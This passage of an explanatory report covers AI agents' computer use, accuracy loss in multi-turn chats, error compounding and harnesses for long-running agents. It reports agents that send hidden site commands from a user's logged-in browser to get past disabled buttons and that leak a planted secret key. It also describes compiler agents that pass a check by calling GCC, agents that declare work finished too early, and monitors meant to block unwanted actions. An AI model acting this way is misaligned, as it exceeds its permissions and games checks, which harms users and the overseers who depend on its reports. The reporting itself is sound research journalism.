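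Permissions need the same care. In the hotel job, the agent was supposed to select a room and leave the personal details to the user. When the moving advertisement and some unresponsive buttons got in the way, GPT-5.5 searched the website's code, found internal commands and sent them from the user's logged-in browser. It reached the right page and received full marks. It had no harmful aim, but an agent with a valid login can get around hidden or disabled buttons this way. A separate browser profile with few logins protects the user better.

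Yuan and colleagues examined 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of the jobs and extracted hidden information from a program in about 14%. A high score can also hide a harmful side effect. In another job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks for uploading a software project to a shared website, but the upload included a secret access key that the testers had planted.

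OpenAI has a more recent test of computer use, with tasks selected because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Without automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Automatic review is a separate check that can block an action before the agent carries it out. It removed about four fifths of Sol's failures but only a quarter of Astra's, perhaps because the failures that remain are harder to recognise. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. The figures cover unwanted actions in general, so they don't show how often a prompt injection would succeed. Even a low success rate could be enough for an attacker, who can put the same text on thousands of pages.

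In Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI combines automatic review with rules about when the agent must ask for confirmation. It also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action, but a task run through the API ends. OpenAI acknowledges that these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

### Who can use it, and what does a job cost?

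The strongest models for computer use require a paid plan. OpenAI offers Astra to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, although at launch an Enterprise administrator had to turn it on. OpenAI added its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to ChatGPT Work on 17 November. Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in its Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans.

Anthropic charges developers $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is 20% less than it set for GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Fable 5.2's fast mode runs up to two and a half times as fast for twice the price.

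The price per token gives little idea of what a job will cost. In the original OSWorld 2.0 tests, Opus 4.8 wrote about 224,000 tokens per job, which would cost $11 even at $50 per million. The average job cost $72, so most of the money must have gone on reading. An agent has to read a new screenshot, and usually reread much of the earlier work, before each action.

Dividing the average cost by the strict success rate gives the cost per job completed without an error. Sai, the third system in this table, comes from Simular, which helped develop OSWorld 2.0 and reported its own result.

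| System | Average cost per job | Strict score | Cost per completed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 |
| Sai | $15.70 | 28.25% | $56 |

The last column leaves out the time someone spends checking which jobs are correct. It also gives no credit for partial work, such as an expense claim that needs two corrections. Prices have been falling. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the model beat Fable 5's best OSWorld 2.0 result at just over a third of the cost.

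Agents have also become faster. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per job on the offline subset, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both times come from simulations, and the subset may not be typical of the whole test, where people need a median of 1.6 hours. Still, an agent that takes 40 minutes can save a person time even if its work needs checking, as long as checking takes much less time than doing the job.

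## Why do assistants get worse in long conversations?

Agents in OSWorld 2.0 often failed because a message partway through a job changed its rules. People put chat assistants in the same position when they ask for something, read the reply and then add a detail they had left out. According to Aschenbrenner, chatbots in 2024 could mostly manage only short exchanges. Today's models can hold much longer conversations, but they still do noticeably worse when a request comes in pieces. Over many messages, they can also stop following their instructions or behaving as they usually do.

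### How long are real conversations?

Most chats are short. MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 that average 3.5 turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. *ShareChat* (2025) covers 142,808 conversations with five assistants, ending in October 2025. These average 4.6 turns, but users chose to publish them, so they are probably longer than most. Dan Petrovic, who runs a marketing agency, counted 3.9 million turns and found a median of two per chat, according to Search Engine Land's *65% of AI chats have no commercial intent, new analysis finds*. His count is a weaker source than a research collection, but a few very long chats could explain why the averages are higher than his median.

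The number of turns is a poor measure of how much work a model does. A user may send forty short messages about a holiday, or one message that sets an agent to work for an hour. Anthropic reports that its staff stepped in 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An agent's context window can therefore fill with files and test results while the user writes almost nothing. The best-known experiments on conversation test the opposite case, in which the user supplies a small amount of text a bit at a time.

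### One request in five messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete requests from existing tests and split each into pieces. One is a school problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. The first piece states the general aim, and each later one adds a fact:

| Message | What the user tells the model | What the model can work out |
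|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question is how long Jay needs to get ready | Nothing yet |
| 2 | He is going to have a snowball fight with his sister | Nothing yet |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | Nothing yet, since the target is unknown |
| 4 | He wants 60 | 3 hours, if he loses none |
| 5 | 2 melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and loses 8 to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 60 / 12 = 5 hours to have 60. A model that has already answered "3 hours" may try to repair that answer instead of starting again. It could work out that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that replacing them takes 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. This is wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra 1.2 hours.

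GPT-4o mini played the user. It chose which piece to reveal next, reworded it conversationally and revealed at most one per message. The tested model was not told that more was coming. It could attempt an answer after any message, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out, so the model often had several chances. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models and ran every request ten times.

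In two control conditions, the model received everything in a single message, either as the original request or as a list of the pieces. If the splitting had lost information, the models would have done badly on the list too, but they kept 95.1% of their original scores on average. These are GPT-4o's results:

| Task | Original request | List of pieces | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 |
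| Query a database | 93.6 | 91.7 | 42.3 |
| Call the right software functions | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 |
| School mathematics | 93.8 | 91.9 | 67.9 |
| Describe a table in a sentence | 42.1 | 32.2 | 20.5 |
| Summarise documents with citations | 23.9 | 23.9 | 10.6 |

Every model did worse on every task when the request came in pieces, and scores fell by an average of 39%. The fall is relative to the original score, so a score of 90 would drop to about 55. Scores also fell for reasoning models, by 36% for o3 and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

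The problem can appear in a chat of only two turns, which is the median length. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting a request into two pieces made the results far less reliable. The models had not run out of context, since most of the tasks took up fewer than 8,000 tokens, which would have fitted into the context window of the original GPT-4.

Whether assistants get worse in long conversations depends on whether a new message changes the whole answer. When the user supplied a German text for translation two sentences at a time, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini did worse than with the complete text, because they didn't have to change the sentences they had already translated.

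### Less able or less reliable?

An average score can fall for two reasons. Suppose a model solves nine out of ten requests when it gets them complete, but averages 60% when they come in pieces. It may have lost the ability to solve three of the nine, while still solving the other six every time. Or it may still be able to solve all nine, but each in only about two runs out of three.

To separate the two, Laban and colleagues looked at how the scores S from the ten runs of each request were spread. If P₉₀ is the 90th percentile, which is close to the best run, and P₁₀ is the 10th, then

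aptitude = P₉₀(S), unreliability = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S).

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 83 to 71 on good runs, but from 70 to 20 on bad ones. Two people who ask for the same thing in the same way can therefore get very different results.

Making the model choose the most probable token every time does little to make conversations more reliable. It almost eliminated the variation in GPT-4o's answers to requests given in full, but in conversations the gap between good and bad runs stayed at about 30 points. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

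### How much of the fall remains in newer models?

Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. The average drop in accuracy was 33%, down from 39%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported results for five models on the same six kinds of task. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model on ChatGPT's free plan, lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-4o lost 19.3. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original experiment, so figures from the two studies are not directly comparable. Within the newer study, Luna's loss was about 70% as large as GPT-4o's, and Grok's about 85%. The Decoder's figures also imply that about 85% of the original fall remained.

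*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger loss. GPT-5.2's average on four of the tasks fell from about 91% with complete requests to 48.5% when the requests came in pieces. (The paper prints 92.7% for complete requests, but its four task scores average 91.1%.) A reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. Liu and colleagues revealed the pieces in a logical order, so a confusing order does not explain the loss.

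The effect also appears outside these six tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports it for questions that require several facts, even when the system can look up documents. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 for the first answer to 59.0 for the next. Follow-up questions may be harder, so this drop is weaker evidence than a test that gives the same request in two ways.

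Researchers disagree about whether tests with simulated users overstate or understate the problem. Laban suspects that performance drops more with real users, because they change their minds. Liu and colleagues point out that the simulated user never objects when the model makes a wrong assumption, though many people would. Both points are reasonable, and no experiment with real users has settled which matters more.

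### Answering before the request is complete

A model that answers early has to guess details the user hasn't given yet. On the Python and mathematics tasks, Laban and colleagues found an average score of 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when its first attempt came in the last fifth. Answering early probably does not explain the whole difference, because some requests may both lead a model to answer early and be harder in other ways.

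Liu and colleagues argue that models learn this habit in training. Developers reward helpful replies and tend to penalise evasive ones, so a model does better by guessing what a typical user would want than by asking one question after another. Laban and colleagues found that warning models that the request would probably be incomplete at first raised scores by only about one percent.

Liu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that neither larger models nor better training can solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information needed to work out what the user wants. That information is missing after Jay's second message, but after the fifth the model has every fact that was in the list, and models do well when given the list.

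### Do a model's own replies mislead it?

The finished conversation differs from the list partly because it also contains the model's earlier replies, including the wrong ones. Laban and colleagues found signs that models build on wrong replies when they should discard them. Final answers in conversations were 20% to 300% longer than answers to complete requests. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer, apparently because they kept parts of earlier attempts.

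To test how much earlier replies affect the final answer, Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 55.0% to 57.7%. The five models had lost nearly 19 points on average when requests came in pieces, so replacing their earlier replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

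This small average combines large changes in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes, while 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model can give different results when it repeats the same conversation. Blanking the replies raised scores for calling software functions by 22.3 points but lowered scores for programming by 13.3, probably because earlier code is often worth keeping. Filler as long as the original replies helped just as much as the single word, so the benefit did not come from shortening the conversation.

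Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone badly and blanked one reply at a time. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one of these changes improved the result. Each conversation had about six replies to try, so some of the improvements may have been due to chance. The harmful replies were not concentrated near the end, so software could not find them by position alone.

A model's earlier mistakes therefore cause part of the loss in performance, but most of the loss remains without them. The model still receives the problem in fragments. The last fragment may contain only the fact that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to recognise that it needs to solve the whole problem again.

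### Can training fix it?

Developers fine-tune chat models mostly on single requests with good replies, so the models get little practice in waiting for the rest of a request or abandoning an answer they have already given. If this is a cause, training on requests split across several messages should help.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method for training a model on its own answers to requests given in full. The model first imitates examples of holding back while information is missing. It then learns to respond to the last piece with the answer it would have given if it had received everything at once. In tests on five models, including versions of Llama with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, this closed most of the gap in performance between requests given in pieces and requests given in full.

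In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a short running record of what the user had said. They report that accuracy falls by up to 65% when models lack such training. The training used only school mathematics problems split into pieces, but the improvement carried over to harder mathematics and to questions about long documents. The models also did better than ones trained on full conversations when both could read the full conversation, so they must have learned more than how to keep a record.

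These results count against Liu and colleagues' claim that better training cannot solve the problem. The same methods may not work as well on the largest commercial models, which start from much higher scores and have had far more training of other kinds.

### Finding a passage in a million tokens

In a long conversation, models may also make poor use of text from much earlier. Laban and colleagues saw this in the summarising task, where the user supplied new documents with each message. After eight messages, 20% of the models' citations were to documents from the last message, but only 8% to documents from an early message such as the second.

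Developers test how well models read long texts by hiding items in them. In the simplest version, one out-of-place sentence lies somewhere in a long document, and a question asks about it. A harder test from OpenAI, called MRCR, uses a long invented conversation in which the user makes the same request eight times, for example for a poem about tapirs, and receives a different poem each time. The model then has to reproduce the third poem. The other seven fit the description almost as well, so it has to keep track of their order. OpenAI gives these results:

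| Length of text | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Astra can therefore almost always find the right one of eight similar passages in a text as long as several novels. This is a large change from the models of early 2025. Lockwood, in *long context*, quotes a report in which the company Chroma found that 18 models of that generation became less reliable as their input grew.

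Finding an item is easier than using a whole conversation because the question describes what to look for. Attention works by matching, and "the third poem about tapirs" closely matches the request that produced the poem. In an ordinary conversation, a new message often doesn't mention the earlier facts it affects. For example, the remark about melting doesn't mention Jay's target of 60 or the earlier answer of 3 hours, but the model has to use the target and discard the answer.

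Noticing that something is missing is harder still, because there is no text to match. AbsenceBench tests this by giving a model a text and a copy with parts removed, then asking which parts are missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 71.2% in 2025 results listed by Willison, but scored only 30.9% when the missing parts were lines from a set of code changes.

Liu and colleagues found direct evidence that access to earlier facts is not the main difficulty in split requests. When they gave GPT-4o mini a memory system that retrieved relevant facts from the conversation, its score rose only from 53.6% to 56.5%. In some settings, strong models use earlier evidence consistently. In *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5 answered 76 of 100 questions correctly in all three conversation states the test compares, while open models deteriorated much more.

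OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes treated a new message as a new goal and lost track of the original request. It reports that Astra is better at adding new requirements without dropping old ones, but gives no figures. The MRCR scores don't measure this ability, since the test never requires a model to reconcile one message with another.

### Drifting from instructions and character

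A company that builds a chatbot usually gives it standing instructions, such as to answer only in French. These instructions come at the start of the context window, so every new message puts more text between them and the next reply. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Kenneth Li and co-workers gave pairs of chatbots standing instructions, had them talk to each other, and checked whether they kept following the instructions. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly within eight rounds. The researchers link this to the model's attention, which is spread over more text as the conversation grows, leaving less for the instructions. Changing the attention calculation to give the instructions more weight reduced the drift.

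Those models are now very old, but much newer ones still had difficulty keeping to instructions. Scale Labs tests whether models retain instructions, remember what the user said, revise documents correctly and stay consistent with their own replies. Gemini 3 Pro scored 65.67 and GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 63.41, and both were among the leaders at the time.

Chat models also have a usual character, the helpful assistant that their developers trained them to be. *The Assistant Axis*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, examined how models depart from it. The researchers recorded the internal signals of three open models while the models played hundreds of roles. The signals varied most along one direction, with roles close to the usual assistant, such as a consultant, at one end and fantastical ones, such as a ghost, at the other. The researchers could then track a model's position along this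 direction during a conversation.

In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant end while they helped with programming. They moved away from it when a user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature, and as they moved away, harmful or bizarre replies became more likely. The subject of a conversation therefore matters as well as its length, and a hundred messages about a spreadsheet may move a model less than twenty about whether it is conscious.

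*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests 16 more recent models for undesirable behaviour. Each model reads real conversations up to each user message and writes the next reply, which another model checks for faults such as flattery or speaking as if the assistant were human. Grok 4.7, which had the lowest rate of violations, failed at least one check in 39% of conversations, compared with 32% of replies to opening messages. Part of this difference arises because a conversation contains several replies, and so more chances to fail.

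Changes in the ranking are better evidence of drift, since every model has the same number of opportunities to make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in continuing conversations, mainly because they flattered users and spoke as if they were human far more often. Claude Opus 5.5 only dropped from fourth to fifth, so the weakness is not permanent.

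Drift is most dangerous when a user is at risk. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation went on. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicidal intentions, but after many messages it could give an answer that went against its safeguards. In October OpenAI reported that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in long test conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. That is a considerable improvement, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even rare failures affect many people.

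### Which remedies work?

Researchers have tested several remedies for split requests on the same four tasks: programming, databases, software functions and mathematics. The last column shows how much of the loss each one recovered.

| Remedy | Model | In pieces | With remedy | Complete request | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat all earlier pieces in every message | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 93.0 | 18% |
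| Restate everything once at the end | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 93.0 | 52% |
| Add a plain summary | GPT-4o mini | 53.6 | 54.7 | 86.9 | 3% |
| Retrieve earlier facts | GPT-4o mini | 53.6 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 9% |
| Rewrite the conversation as one request | GPT-4o mini | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 61% |
| Rewrite the conversation as one request | GPT-5.2 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 57% |

The first two rows come from Laban and colleagues and the others from Liu and colleagues. Restating everything at the end would work less well in practice than these results suggest, because the software has to identify which message is the last, and in this experiment it also told the model that its earlier answers had been wrong.

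Liu and colleagues' rewriting method used one model call to turn the conversation into a single clear request and another to answer it. The rewriter followed rules that a model had derived from a few failed conversations. One rule was to collect only what the user had said and ignore the assistant's replies. This rule may explain why rewriting did so much better than a plain summary, which can carry the assistant's wrong guesses along with the user's facts.

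Users can do much the same by hand. Laban and colleagues recommend starting a new chat when a conversation goes wrong, after asking the model to list everything the user has told it. In their experiment, GPT-4o scored 90.9 on these four tasks when it received all the pieces in one message. Users should expect somewhat worse results, since the model may leave something out of the list. It is worth checking that the list contains the user's requirements and none of the model's assumptions.

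Users can't correct a drift in character so directly. Anthropic's researchers limited how far a model's internal signals could move from the assistant end of the line. This roughly halved harmful replies to prompts designed to draw the model out of character, without lowering its scores on tests of ability, but only someone who runs the model can do it. Users can start a new chat, which removes the messages that caused the drift but also everything useful in the conversation. That loss matters much more when they are partway through a long program than when they are asking a simple question.

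## What does an agent need to work alone for days?

When a chat goes wrong, the user can open a new one and restate the request. An agent that works through a weekend has nobody to do this for it, and it may take thousands of steps. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability

pⁿ.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has even odds of finishing a job of 69 steps, since 0.99⁶⁹ is almost exactly one half. Other levels of accuracy give these approximate lengths:

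| Success per step | Steps at 50% odds | Steps at 80% odds | Steps at 99% odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent can complete longer tasks without making fewer mistakes if it catches and repairs the ones it makes. Suppose it errs on 1% of its steps. If it repairs nine in ten of those errors, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the task length it has an even chance of completing rises from 69 steps to 693. If it repairs half of them, the length rises to only 138.

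### Are long answers doomed?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun used the same arithmetic to argue against language models in general. In a seminar that PPC Land describes, he reasoned that if each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. In posts reproduced in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that training could reduce e, but argued that only a model that did not write token by token could avoid the problem.

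Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Under these assumptions, a 1% error rate per token would give an answer of about 70 tokens only a 50% chance of being right. Reasoning models often reach correct answers after thousands of tokens, so at least one assumption must be badly wrong.

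*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects the assumption that every token is equally likely to be wrong. It argues that a few key tokens carry most of the risk, while the rest are nearly safe. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and every other token has a 0.001% chance. The whole answer would be right about 81% of the time. If every token had a 1% chance of error, it would be right about once in 23,000 attempts.

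Miranda concentrates on recovery. Suppose work goes off track with probability e at each step, and a checker brings it back with probability r. In the long run, the chance that it is on track at any given moment settles at

r / (e + r).

With e at 1% and r at 9%, that is 90%, however long the job lasts. Miranda offers this kind of model as a hypothesis to test against data, and it holds only if somebody or something notices the error while it can still be undone. An agent can fix a faulty function by rewriting it, but not an email it has already sent.

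### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Steps are hard to count in real work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured jobs instead by the time a person needs for them, and proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of that time. Let T be the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, which METR calls its time horizon. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

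S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

T, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, works like a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To succeed 80% of the time, an agent needs tasks about a third as long as T, and to succeed 99% of the time, about a seventieth as long.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of 59 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 15 minutes. Ord's formula predicts 19 minutes for the 80% length. Across models, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found the 80% lengths to be four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths, a somewhat larger gap than a constant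 risk allows.

People fitted the formula much less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and still more than 20% at 12 hours, where a constant risk would leave 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives.)

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data had added a parameter k:

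S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

When k is 1, the risk is constant, and when k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. For workers with the same T, the three values of k predict these success rates:

| Length of task | Constant risk (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of T | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
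| Twice T | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times T | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The revision makes agents look better at long tasks and worse at short ones. An agent would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than a thousandth of T. Ord considers such figures deeply uncertain, because METR's curve fits the data about as well and puts the task length for 99% reliability twenty times higher.

The risk of failure per minute can also appear to fall during a task even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose the risk is constant within each task, but half of the tasks at each length are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. The average success rate is 45% at one hour and 36% at two. If every task had the same constant risk, a 45% success rate at one hour would imply 20% at two, so the mixture looks like a falling risk.

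Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's usual curves cannot distinguish these cases, and suggests using repeated runs of the same task. If an agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others of the same length, differences between tasks explain much of the pattern. In one release of METR's data, the repeated runs are evidence against a falling risk for all five leading models, under several assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In the next release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. We still don't know whether an agent that gets through the first day of a project without failing is less likely to fail on the second.

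### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how reliably models carry out individual steps, using a task simple enough that neither planning nor knowledge could be the obstacle. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right. When they answered without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns.

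The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When the history had no errors, models with more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect at turn 100. Models made more mistakes as the share of errors in the history rose, and larger models were no more resistant to this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict text, and a series of wrong sums is most likely to be followed by another wrong sum.

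Reasoning stopped earlier mistakes from causing later ones. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right result rather than a plausible continuation. They may also have ignored their old answers, which their reasoning never mentioned. Deleting old turns helped models that didn't reason, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

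In another test, the models received many words at once. Without reasoning, none could reliably add up more than six of them. With reasoning, the leading models of 2025 could complete the number of steps shown below with 80% accuracy. The last column applies the formula pⁿ to these results.

| Model | Steps | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
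| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

These models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, yet GPT-5 could do a job 18 times as long as the longest Gemini could do, so small gains in accuracy can matter a lot for agents. However, the task is more like bookkeeping than a project, because it has one correct path and its scoring gives no credit for repairing a mistake.

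### A million steps without an error

Software can remove most errors from a job by voting on each step, provided the steps are small and can be defined in advance. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle on which Apple's researchers had seen reasoning models fail. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a model handles one move and contains only the information needed for it. The software repeats the call until one answer is a set number of votes ahead of every other, and discards answers with warning signs such as a faulty format.

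If a model gives the right move with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If each vote is right 99% of the time and a move needs a lead of three votes to win, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a million moves. That gives a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of four raises the chance to 99%. Fairly small models without reasoning were good enough.

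Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at each step. If a misleading prompt pushes every call towards the same mistake, more votes make that mistake more likely to win. Most large projects also have no list of steps to vote on, because the workers have to discover them as they go.

### Two weeks on a compiler

One such project is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the C programming language in two weeks in early 2026. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000. By Aschenbrenner's conversion, the tokens they wrote amount to about 11 years of one person's thinking at work. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code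 and can build Linux 6.9, a version of the Linux operating system's core.

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, specified the goal and parts of the design, then spent most of the effort on the harness, the software around a model that runs its tools, stores its notes and decides what enters its context window. Its core was a loop of a few lines that started a new session whenever the last one ended. The rest of the harness had to make sure that each new session did something useful.

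### A plan, and a definition of done

Agents left alone tend to attempt too much at once. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of earlier advice from Anthropic, describes agents that ran out of context in the middle of a feature and left broken, undocumented code. In later sessions, agents sometimes saw how much already existed and declared the project finished. Carlini therefore prompted each agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its current piece and work out what to do next.

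Anthropic went further in a harness for building web applications. A planning agent turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a second agent wrote the program, and a third tested it. The planner left most technical details open, because a wrong decision would have affected everything built on it. A one-sentence request for a tool to make retro video games became 16 features, which the agents built in ten stages. Before each stage, the builder and the tester agreed in writing on what would count as finished, with 27 criteria for the stage that included the level editor.

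Agents can still satisfy a definition in the wrong way. To start Linux on an ordinary PC, the new compiler had to produce a piece of 16-bit code that fitted into 32 kilobytes, but its version took up more than 60. The agents got around this by having it call GCC, the established compiler it was meant to match, for that part. The result would pass a test that checks only whether Linux starts.

### What survives a full context window

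A context window of a million tokens could have held less than 1% of what the compiler agents wrote. When the window fills, a harness can use compaction, which lets the same session continue from a summary. The summary may leave out the reasons for earlier decisions, as Patel found with Claude Code.

Alternatively, the harness can clear the window and start a fresh session with a handover document. Anthropic found this essential with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began to wrap up work early when it seemed to be nearing the end of its window, even after compaction. A reset also removes the record of old mistakes, which should help models that tend to repeat them. But the new session has only the information in the handover document.

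The compiler agents started every session with an empty context window. Carlini had them keep detailed introductory files and progress notes, and when they were stuck on a bug, they often listed the approaches that had failed. Even so, they spent considerable time at the start of a session working out the state of the project. To keep useless text out of the context window, the harness's tests printed a few lines at most and wrote the details to a log file. Each error was logged with the word ERROR and the cause on the same line so that a search would find both.

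In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a combination of notes and search for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, its coding tool. Astra keeps notes from one window to the next without compressing them again each time, and it can search earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from the notes. Anthropic's service for hosting agents also keeps a complete log of events outside the window, according to *The Agentic Runtime*. A searchable history loses much less than a summary, but an agent that has forgotten a ban on a certain software library has no reason to search for the ban, as is also true with other stored notes.

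### Checks from outside the model

An agent can repair nine errors in ten only if something detects them, and models often miss errors in their own work that they would fix in someone else's. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026).

A second model can check the work. In Anthropic's harness for web applications, this model clicked through the running program as a user would. At first it often found a real fault but dismissed it as unimportant and approved the work. It graded sensibly only after several rounds of changes to its instructions, and it still missed bugs in less obvious places. In one comparison, judged by one person, a single agent built a game-making tool whose games did not respond to the controls. The full harness produced a tool with playable games, though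 one level had a wall that the player couldn't get past, and it cost more than 20 times as much.

The system in *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) runs existing coding agents in repeated rounds of planning, coding and testing, and keeps the final evaluation separate from the tests the agent runs while it works. After three rounds, three combinations of model and harness improved by an average of 52% on three sets of software tasks. Some of that gain may come from the extra computation, as with the experiments on revising essays.

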